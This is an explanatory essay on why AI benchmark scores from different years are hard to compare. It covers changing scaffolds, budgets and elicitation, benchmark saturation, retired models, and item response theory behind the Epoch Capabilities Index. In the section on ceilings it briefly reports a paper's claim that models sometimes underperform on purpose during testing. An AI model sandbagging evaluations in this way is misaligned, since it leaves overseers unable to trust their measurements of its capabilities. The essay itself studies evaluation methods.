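# Comparing AI capability scores across years when prompting, scaffolds and budgets have changed

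## Why a score from 2023 and a score from 2026 do not line up

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to rank models released in the same month and to measure how fast AI is improving over the years. The second use is harder because, by the time the newer model is released, the tasks have often changed, the older model may no longer be available, and testers have found ways to get better results from a model.

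A model's test score depends on the tasks and on the *setup*, which is the prompt, software, tools and budget that testers used. Asking a question on its own and asking it after five worked examples are two different setups. A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps, for example by running the model's commands on a computer and feeding the output back to it. The *inference budget* is the limit on the time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the model may use on a task, such as twenty hours. *Elicitation* is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including all of the above as well as repeated attempts and fine-tuning, which is extra training on similar tasks.

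### One benchmark, two scores

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In each task, the model gets a real bug report or feature request along with the project's code, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that passes the project's tests. The best model of October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, which has extra safeguards.

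The apparent gain is 93.5 points in under three years. Much of it is surely real, since clever prompting could not have brought Claude 2 anywhere near 95%. But the two scores are less comparable than the shared benchmark name suggests.

| | Claude 2, October 2023 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.96% | 95.5% |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500, picked out by engineers |
| Access to the code | Files found by keyword search and pasted into the prompt | Not stated with the score |
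| Tools and scaffold | None | Not stated with the score |
| Reasoning setting | None described | Maximum effort |
| Context (text the model can take in at once) | 13,000 tokens, the best of three limits | Up to 1 million tokens |
| Attempts | One patch per task | Average of five trials |
| Tokens, time or cost per task | Limited by the context and the single patch | Not stated with the score |

The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far too much for a prompt, so the keyword search selected which files to include. In about 65% of the tasks, the search at the 13,000-token limit found none of the files that the real fix had changed. Even a perfect programmer would have struggled to pass most of those tasks. Still, when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose only to 4.8%, so the search was only part of the problem and the model itself was also weak. They described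 their setup as a baseline of the simplest approaches and encouraged others to try tools and agents (models that work in many steps on their own).

The tasks changed too. The 2026 score comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI created in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks and discard those with vague instructions or with tests that rejected correct fixes, leaving 500 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). Some of Claude 2's failures in 2023 may therefore have been caused by flawed tasks.

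The cleaning was incomplete. In a later audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, OpenAI found that 82 (59.4%) had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set. A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 tasks on average, so Mythos 5 must be passing at least about 60 of the flawed ones. It may be good at guessing requirements that nobody wrote down, or it may remember some of the published fixes, since every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from training. Anthropic does screen its results for memorization, but the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

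The largest unknown is what the newer score cost to produce. Anthropic plots score against cost for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but not for Verified, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical fix cost ten cents or fifty dollars.

### Tests fill up

A score of 95.5% also leaves little room for the next model to improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to law, reached this point earlier. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best model scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

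A test in this state is *saturated*, meaning models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a far worse one will both score 0%, so a test can compare models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. Because models are improving quickly, their scores don't stay in that range for long.

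*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone would produce). The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the first and fifth models at 95.45% and 93.94%, a difference of three questions, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. These scores give a saturation index of 0.97, in the top of the five bands that Akhtar and colleagues use. However, their error formula uses the square root of the number of questions, to keep very large tests from dominating the results. With all 198 questions counted, the index drops to 0.64,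 in the middle band. Using their own formula, they find saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and more of it in older ones. Changing the formula in this way barely affects the order of the benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stay in the same band, so the finding that nearly half are saturated is only approximate.

When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two can't be compared directly. Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, and the best model at the time scored 13.4% on it. That is far below GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU because the new exam is harder. Estimating how much harder requires *linking*, which means putting scores from different tests on one scale by using something the tests share. If several models have taken both exams, for instance, their pairs of scores give an idea of the difference in difficulty. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks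 like this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability designed to outlast any one test.

### Old models go away

Linking would be much easier if testers could run every old model on every new test, but they often can't when a company keeps the model on its own servers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down the original GPT-4, from March 2023, on 26 March 2026. The company set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the June 2023 version, GPT-4 Turbo, and o1, its first "reasoning" model. A newer OpenAI list schedules GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on 11 December 2026, when GPT-5 will have been available for sixteen months, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to shut down on 14 January 2027.

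Some models can still be run after they are retired. OpenAI may let a developer pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can keep running it for as long as the hardware and software last. Otherwise, only the published score and whatever the testers wrote down about the setup remain. If they left out the token limit in 2023, nobody can now rerun the model to see how much the limit mattered.

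### Testers learn

Early testers of large language models relied mostly on few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples above the question and letting the model continue the pattern. Vals AI prints a few-shot prompt for GPQA, with five science questions and their worked answers ahead of the real question. It also prints a prompt that has no examples and uses chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling the model to reason step by step before answering. The two practices overlapped, and the worked answers in the first prompt also contain reasoning.

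Then developers began training models to reason at length without being told to, o1 among the first, and testers had to decide how much thinking to allow. In the GPQA runs by Vals AI, GPT-3.5 used about 1,300 tokens per question and Claude Opus 4.6, with its thinking switched on, about 20,600. (Claude Opus 4.5 scored six points lower with thinking off, one small example of how far a setup can move a score.)

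For long tasks, the scaffold was the bigger change. Claude 2 had one prompt and one reply, while a current model may open files, run programs, read the errors and try again for hours. FrontierSWE, a set of very large engineering problems that Anthropic also reports results on, allows 20 hours per task.

Scaffolds and budgets keep changing even within a single year. Anthropic switched harnesses for Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, after finding that the old one ran into 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort level. It attributes changes in a Mythos score on OSWorld, where models operate a desktop computer, to a bug fix and a rise in the token limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, and it runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its machines.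 So even two SWE-bench Verified scores from 2026 need checking before anyone compares them.

Testers have good reason to change the setup. A tester who kept the 2023 prompt for consistency would learn little about what a model trained to use tools can do. Choosing whether to hold the setup fixed or give each model its best setup means choosing the *target quantity*, the exact thing the comparison is meant to estimate. Better reporting helps with either choice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows a curve of performance at different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, so a later tester can at least look for the point that matches a given effort.

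### Who needs the comparison

Forecasters need scores that are comparable across years because they extend past trends. They often favor the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organization METR. It is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Any error in the slope of a trend carries forward when forecasters extrapolate it. If testers worked harder on the later models than on the early ones, part of the slope comes from that extra effort.

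Evaluators need even more precision to tell whether progress is speeding up, because they are looking for a change in the slope. METR (2026) reports that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so it has had to build longer tasks. In April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee, writing that month, could not tell from this whether the apparent acceleration was real. Epoch AI later tested for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models have no external tools. Epoch gives that setup and a shortage of early data as possible reasons.

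Developers have put such comparisons into their safety rules. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic counts a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress as crossing a risk threshold if the automation of AI research is the likely cause. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold. Part of the evidence was its own version of the ECI, on which the model's jump above the trend line was about as large as the previous jump. Anthropic took this as a sign of steady improvement. It also cited unpublished internal measures. Its automated research tasks could no longer settle the question because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. OpenAI also describes tracking and forecasting progress in coding as an important part of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework.

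In each of these cases, someone subtracts an old score from a new one or fits a line through many scores, which also relies on differences between scores. What must they hold fixed, measure or assume for those differences to be valid?

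## Which capability is being compared

A model has one score on a benchmark for each possible setup, and nobody tries most of the setups. A researcher therefore has to decide which of these scores to compare before subtracting an old one from a new one.

Write S(m, e) for the average score that model m would get on a given set of tasks if a tester ran it many times under setup e. Comparisons across years aim at one of four target quantities:

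| Target quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Fixed-setup score | S(m, e) under one setup, the same for every model |
| Best score of its day | The highest S(m, e) over the setups known when m was new |
| Updated score | The highest S(m, e) over the setups known today |
| Ceiling | The highest S(m, e) over every setup that anyone could ever devise, within stated limits |

A model's updated score is never below the best score of its day, because today's testers still know the old methods. Its ceiling is never below its updated score. For a model released this week, the best score of its day and the updated score are the same.

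### What each quantity is good for

The fixed-setup score keeps the prompt, tools and budget the same, as in a controlled experiment, so only the model can have caused a difference in scores. Choosing a setup that suits both models is hard, because an old prompt hides much of what a new model can do and a new scaffold may need more context than an old model can take in. The tester also needs either a working copy of the old model or a full record of the old setup.

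An economist who wants to explain when companies began to rely on coding agents needs the best score each model could get with the methods of its day, because nobody in 2023 could use a 2026 scaffold. Published scores may understate this, since they show only the best result that someone found and chose to report. A benchmark written in 2025 has no scores from 2023, and a tester who runs a 2023 model on it now has to avoid using anything learned since then.

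The updated score separates progress in the models from progress in using them. It also matters for safety, since anyone who downloaded a model in 2024 can run it in today's scaffolds. The tester may adapt the method to the old model, which a fixed-setup comparison doesn't allow, for instance by rewriting the tool instructions in a format it can use. Retired models can't be retested, and even when an obsolete model is still available, few testers want to spend weeks tuning a scaffold for it.

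When a developer is deciding whether a model is safe to release, the model's maximum capability matters most. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may find better elicitation later and because models sometimes underperform on purpose. METR also treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more tokens and repeated submissions, but in a single scaffold, and still describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

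No experiment can observe the ceiling, though some give a glimpse of how far it lies above an ordinary score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds each on CORE-Bench, where models try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. If a tester could always pick the right scaffold for each task in advance, both models would score 100%. (Some of that may be luck, as three scaffolds also mean three attempts.)

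The ceiling also needs limits to be meaningful, because a prompt can contain the answer and enough fine-tuning turns an old model into a new one. Anyone measuring it has to specify how much help and how much money still count as elicitation.

### Dividing a gain between model and setup

Suppose testers run an old model and a new model, each under both an old setup and a new one, and the new setup is the best known today for both models. The scores in this example are invented.

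| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

Comparing the best score each model got in its own day gives a gain of 50 points, from 20% to 70%. Comparing updated scores gives a gain of 35 points, from 35% to 70%. A fixed-setup comparison gives 20 or 35 points, depending on which setup the tester fixes. The ceilings are unknown, but they are at least 35% for the older model and 70% for the newer one.

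The model's share of the 50-point gain depends on whether the model or the setup is changed first. Changing the model first raises the score from 20% to 40%, and changing the setup then raises it to 70%, so the model contributes 20 points and the setup 30. Changing the setup first raises the score from 20% to 35%, and changing the model then raises it to 70%, so the setup contributes 15 points and the model 35. Averaging the two orders gives 27.5 points for the model and 22.5 for the setup.

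The new model alone adds 20 points and the new setup alone adds 15. The other 15 points appear only when both change, which statisticians call an interaction. Perhaps the new scaffold shows the model its error messages, and only the new model is good enough to make much use of them. Those points depend on both the messages and the ability to understand them, so crediting them all to either the model or the setup is arbitrary. There is no true split to estimate, but averaging, which gives 7.5 points to each, is a reasonable convention.

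Whether there is an interaction at all depends on the units. The new model solves twice as many tasks as the old one under either setup, so there is no interaction in the ratio of successes. But the new model fails on a quarter fewer tasks than the old one under the old setup (60% versus 80%) and on less than half as many under the new setup (30% versus 65%), so there is an interaction in the ratio of failures.

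*Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), a chemistry paper with the same two-by-two design, calls one contribution larger only if the difference between the two averages exceeds the size of the interaction. In the invented example, the difference is 5 points and the interaction is 15, so the data don't support saying that either the model or the setup mattered more.

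Real scores sometimes pass that test. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* includes all four cells for two Claude models on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 22% without thinking and 53% with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 36% and 78%. Of the 56 points between the lowest and highest scores, the newer model accounts for 14 and thinking for 42 if the model changes first, or 25 and 31 if thinking is added first. The averages are 19.5 for the model and 36.5 for thinking. The 17-point difference between them is larger than the 11-point interaction, so thinking contributed more in either order. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had thinking when it came out, and it scored 58% with 64,000 tokens. The gain between the two models' best listed scores was only 20 points.

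*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks, which measured safety rather than capability. It found that the interaction between model and scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in results, and that the scaffold's own average effect was about as small. Even so, changing the scaffold moved one model's safety score on one benchmark by 47.5 points. A small average interaction is therefore only weak evidence that changing the scaffold would affect any two particular models equally.

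### When only two cells exist

Often only the 20% and 70% scores are recorded. The total gain is 50 points, but it can't be divided between the model and the setup. The old model might have scored 20% under the new setup, or 65%, and no statistical method can determine which, because the model and the setup changed together.

A tester can still recover the 40% by running the new model under the old setup, if someone recorded that setup. This gives one of the two orders, with 20 points for the model, then 30 for the setup. Getting the 35% requires running the old model under the new setup. If the old model is no longer available, the tester can't get the updated score, the interaction or the average of the two orders.

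Public data have many such gaps. *Coding Agents Have Converged*, a 2026 analysis of the SWE-bench leaderboard, could not place 54% of submissions in a grid of models and scaffolds. Even among the submissions it could place, teams had chosen their model and scaffold together, so an apparent scaffold effect also reflects the work of fitting one to the other. Overlap makes a sparse grid usable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) can separate the effects of scaffolds from those of benchmarks largely because one scaffold ran on eight benchmarks.

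### Three hard cases

A developer may train a model inside the company's own scaffold until the model knows every command. A fixed-setup comparison in that scaffold favors the model, while one in an unfamiliar scaffold hides part of what it learned. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* lists a better match between model and scaffold as a possible source of gains in its own right, and concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The best score of its day and the updated score handle this case better because they let each model use the scaffold that suits it. A researcher who needs a fixed setup can at least report results in two scaffolds, including one that neither developer built.

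Models are now trained to do reasoning that testers once had to elicit with prompts, so a gain once credited to elicitation is now credited to the model. The thinking budget is still part of the setup, but it is hard to hold constant. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose modeling the logarithm of the computation a model spends on a question as a sum of terms for the question's demands, the model's own tendency to think at length, outside factors such as hardware, and noise. Two models with the same token limit may therefore do very different amounts of thinking. Researchers running a fixed-setup study have to state whether they hold constant the limit or the amount of thinking the models actually do.

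An old model that cannot use tools scores 0% in a scaffold that accepts only tool commands. This is a correct fixed-setup score but a poor guide to anything else. In the invented example, replacing the 35% with 0% changes the averages to 45 points for the model and 5 for the setup. The updated score avoids this problem because the tester can go back to the old prompt and get 20%, which makes the averages 35 and 15. Fine-tuning the old model to use tools might raise its score further, but whether that counts depends on the researcher's limits on elicitation.

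### Saying what a score means

None of these cases has an answer until the researcher defines "capable", and this is Jo and Wilson's main argument. They compare AI benchmarks with a program for detecting a rare disease, where everyone knows what success is and can choose a measure to fit. General-purpose models have no such agreed purpose. Testers infer capability from scores, and that inference always relies on a theory of capability, stated or not. Testers who average right and wrong answers, for example, treat every question as equally informative and every error as random noise unrelated to ability.

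Jo and Wilson think that assumption is tolerable for people and wrong for AI. They write a model's score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the underlying capability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of its phrasing, r(h) of settings such as the randomness of the output, g(c) of the context, including instructions from the tester, and εᵢ is noise. The dots stand for other influences. Adding more questions averages away the noise, but it leaves the effects of settings and context in place, because they can push many answers in the same direction. A comparison across years also needs those effects to differ between models. The new setup in the invented example adds 15 points to one model and 30 to the other, so no single value of g(c) fits both.

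They propose that testers fill in an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they modeled, averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. In their own experiment, on seven small open models, a Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Both numbers are right, because the ability estimate accounts for question difficulty and accuracy does not. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

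One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools whose simplicity lets developers work quickly. Jo and Wilson accept this use but point out that people later reuse the scores for other purposes. Comparing scores across years is nearly always such reuse, since testers in 2023 weren't planning for comparisons with 2026. Another objection is that a benchmark should predict real-world results, whether or not its scores have a clear meaning. Jo and Wilson agree that real-world results are the final test. However, a forecaster who doesn't know what a score measures has little warning of when it will stop predicting those results.

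### Epoch's rule for models with several settings

The choice of setting can noticeably change a model's score on the ECI. An early version, which covered models released up to September 2025, scored each setting as a separate model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four entries, ranging from 136.22 without thinking to 139.22 with 64,000 tokens of thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.07 without thinking and 142.50 with it. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the 3.3 points between the best entries of the two models, which came out seven months apart.

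Epoch has since changed the rule. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and inference provider (the company running the model), and calculates one ECI from those scores. It combines results only for releases with the same name and date, so different versions of GPT-4o stay separate. Epoch aims to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, but the rule can use only the setups that someone happened to run. For an old model that nobody has revisited, the best result may be well below the updated score.

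A model's best results on different benchmarks may also come from different settings. In the earlier data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on OTIS Mock AIME with 64,000 thinking tokens, but on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, it scored highest with 16,000. Testing a model at more settings gives more chances for a score to be high by luck. If five settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. This favors recent models if they come with more effort levels than older ones.

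*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's extension of the index, makes the opposite choice and gives every effort level a separate entry. Readers can then compare models at a stated effort, but each entry is based on fewer scores. This may explain oddities in the early ECI, such as GPT-5 having a slightly lower ECI at high effort than at medium effort (149.63 against 150), despite scoring higher on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath.

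*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and "GPT-5 (medium)" at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now gives the 150 to GPT-5 as a whole, which changed what a point on the scale means as well as the scores of individual models. Epoch's documentation does not date the change, so anyone comparing an ECI value saved in 2025 with a current one needs to check whether the older value belongs to a model or to a single setting.

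## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

Linking two exams requires working out how hard each one is. The best evidence is how well models do on each exam, but that also depends on how capable the models are. *Item response theory* (IRT) addresses this by estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Psychometricians developed it for human exams, where students often take different versions of a test, and Epoch AI adapted it for the ECI.

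### The Rasch model

The simplest version, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability C and each question a difficulty D. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(C − D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

| C − D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
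| Chance of a right answer | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The gap between ability and difficulty is in *logits*, so it equals the logarithm of the odds of success. If two models have abilities of 2 and 1, their odds on a question of difficulty 0 are 7.4 and 2.7. On a question of difficulty 3, their odds fall to 0.37 and 0.14, but the first model's odds are still 2.7 times the second's. Truong and Koyejo (2025) show in *AI Measurement Science* that difficulty always cancels out of this ratio, so if the Rasch model is right, the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every question.

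Nobody can observe C or D directly. What researchers have is a table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each question, and they look for the abilities and difficulties that would make those results most probable. Write x = 1 for a right answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. The probability of the whole table, called the *likelihood*, is the product of one factor for each answer:

P^x × (1 − P)^(1 − x)

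A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until this product is as large as possible. An unanswered question contributes no factor, so the method still works when answers are missing. This is essential for AI benchmarks because, as Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, most of the table's entries are missing.

The Rasch model also gives a reason to report plain percentages, because the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that the individual answers do. Suppose an AI model of ability 1 tries two questions, with difficulties 0 and 2. It has a 53% chance of getting only the easier one right and a 7% chance of getting only the harder one right. The first result is 7.4 times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same at every level of ability. So if a researcher knows that the model got exactly one question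 right, finding out which one adds no information about its ability.

### Discrimination

This depends on every question separating strong models from weak ones equally well. Real questions vary, and one with a wrong answer key may not separate them at all. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a *discrimination*, α:

P = σ(α(C − D))

With α = 2, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of success instead of 73%, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance instead of 27%. With α close to 0, every model has about a 50% chance.

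Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, scoring an answer as correct if the benchmark rewards it. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. When discrimination varies like this, a plain percentage loses information, because success on a high-discrimination question is better evidence of ability than success on a low-discrimination one.

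Estimating the extra parameter takes more data, and AI researchers have a few hundred models, while designers of human tests may have thousands of students. If every model above some ability level answers a question correctly and every model below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as α grows, so there is no best value. If every model fails a question, its estimated difficulty grows without limit for the same reason. The usual remedy is *regularization*, which penalizes extreme values.

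Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much regularization helps by splitting their models at random into two halves and fitting each half separately. On one benchmark, AdvBench, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. With regularization they kept 68%, which is much better but still a reason not to trust the estimate for any single question.

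### Choosing a zero and a unit

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does halving all of them and doubling every discrimination. The parameters are therefore not *identified*, meaning that many sets of values fit the data equally well. Researchers solve this by choosing a zero and a unit. They can give one test a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, or assign abilities to two models, as Epoch AI does with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

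The choice of zero and unit is harmless, but no model is "twice as capable" as another in any useful sense, because moving the zero would change the ratio. One gain can still be twice as large as another, because changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect the ratio of two differences.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on a convention about the shape of the curve. If a researcher replaces every C and D with e^C and e^D and rewrites the formula to match, the predictions stay the same, but steady growth of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year. The scores alone can't show which description is better.

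### How a bridge model links two tests

Suppose an old model has been run only on an easy test and a new model only on a hard one. A *bridge model* that has been run on both tests can link them. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 2 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Bridge model | 88% | 12% | 1 |
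| New model | Not taken | 50% | 2 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. The bridge model scores 88% on the same test, so its ability is one unit higher, at 1. It scores 12% on the hard test, so its ability is one unit below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 2. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 2, and the measured progress from the old model to the new one is 2 units.

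Suppose the testers ran the bridge model on the hard test in a poor scaffold, and better elicitation would have given it 27%. The easy test still puts the bridge model's ability at 1, but a score of 27% means its ability is only half a unit below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 1.5, and so is the new model's ability. The measured progress is a quarter smaller, although the old and new models' scores haven't changed.

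Poor elicitation on the easy test would have the opposite effect, making the bridge model look weaker, the hard test easier and the progress smaller. If better elicitation raised the bridge model by half a unit on both tests, to 95% and 27%, the hard test's estimated difficulty would stay at 2. So a bridge model needs equally good elicitation on both tests, even if that elicitation isn't perfect.

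Extra bridge models help if their errors differ. If there were ten bridge models like this one and testers under-elicited only one of them, the hard test would come out at 1.55 instead of the correct 1.5. If testers under-elicited all ten in the same way, it would come out at 2 again. This could easily happen if the creators of a new benchmark run every older model in a scaffold they designed for the latest ones.

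Without a bridge model, each test would have its own zero and the comparison would be impossible. One bridge model is enough here only because the example uses assumed slopes. If the hard test's slope were also unknown, testers would need at least two bridge models of different ability, because a single score can't determine both slope and difficulty.

### A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their equation is

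score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope mostly reflects how varied the questions are. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in capability, but only over a narrow range. Varied questions cover a wider range, but less precisely. For example, a model of ability 0 averages 50% on two Rasch questions whether their difficulties are both 0 or are −2 and 2. A model of ability 2 averages 88% on the first pair and 74% on the second, so scores on the second pair rise more slowly over that range.

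Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests. Their main analysis uses only data from 2023 onward.

They were fitting average scores rather than single right or wrong answers, so instead of using the likelihood above, they minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a regularization penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. The fit uses no release dates or training budgets, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

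The estimated abilities are 1.40 for Claude 2, 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort. These values changed little when Ho and colleagues used a different benchmark to fix the scale. They also replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fit about as well. The R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fitted line or curve explains) was 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve. The S-curve is a sensible choice, but these data don't favor it over the line.

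### How fast capability grew

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted their statistical model 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54 and most estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the result doesn't seem to depend on any small group of benchmarks.

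Adding the data from before 2023 makes more difference, lowering the estimate to 0.42. In a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch says it left those years out of the index because its data on them are sparse and the noisy estimates could mislead. That is a fair reason, but the choice of starting year still changes the estimated speed by about a quarter. (The paper also tests whether growth sped up.)

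To give the units a concrete meaning, the researchers compared capability with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath had a higher R² than the combined scale, at 0.97, but on only about ten models.

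The fitted formula is time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), so a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around 5 months, but a footnote gives about 4, which matches the formula. A doubling time of 5 months would correspond to growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval.

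### The ECI's current model

The ECI uses the same equation on a different scale, but Epoch AI has replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. The Epoch AI model treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1. The draw is centered on the predicted score μ and has a standard deviation of

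2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 0.1, a typical error is 10 percentage points when the predicted score is 50%, and 6 points when it is 10%. The fit estimates s separately for each benchmark, so a benchmark with erratic scores has less influence on the results.

The fit sets the scale's zero by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero, and its unit by requiring the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. Epoch then rescales the results so that two reference models score 130 and 150. Those two models have no error margins, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

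Some scores need adjusting before the fit. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25%. Psychometricians often handle this with a third parameter for guessing, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(α(C − D))

Epoch AI gets a similar effect by rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as 0%. A score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. It also adjusts the top of the scale when it knows how many questions are faulty. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so a model could earn at most 57% on those tiers, and Epoch counts 57% as 100%.

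WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. So a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

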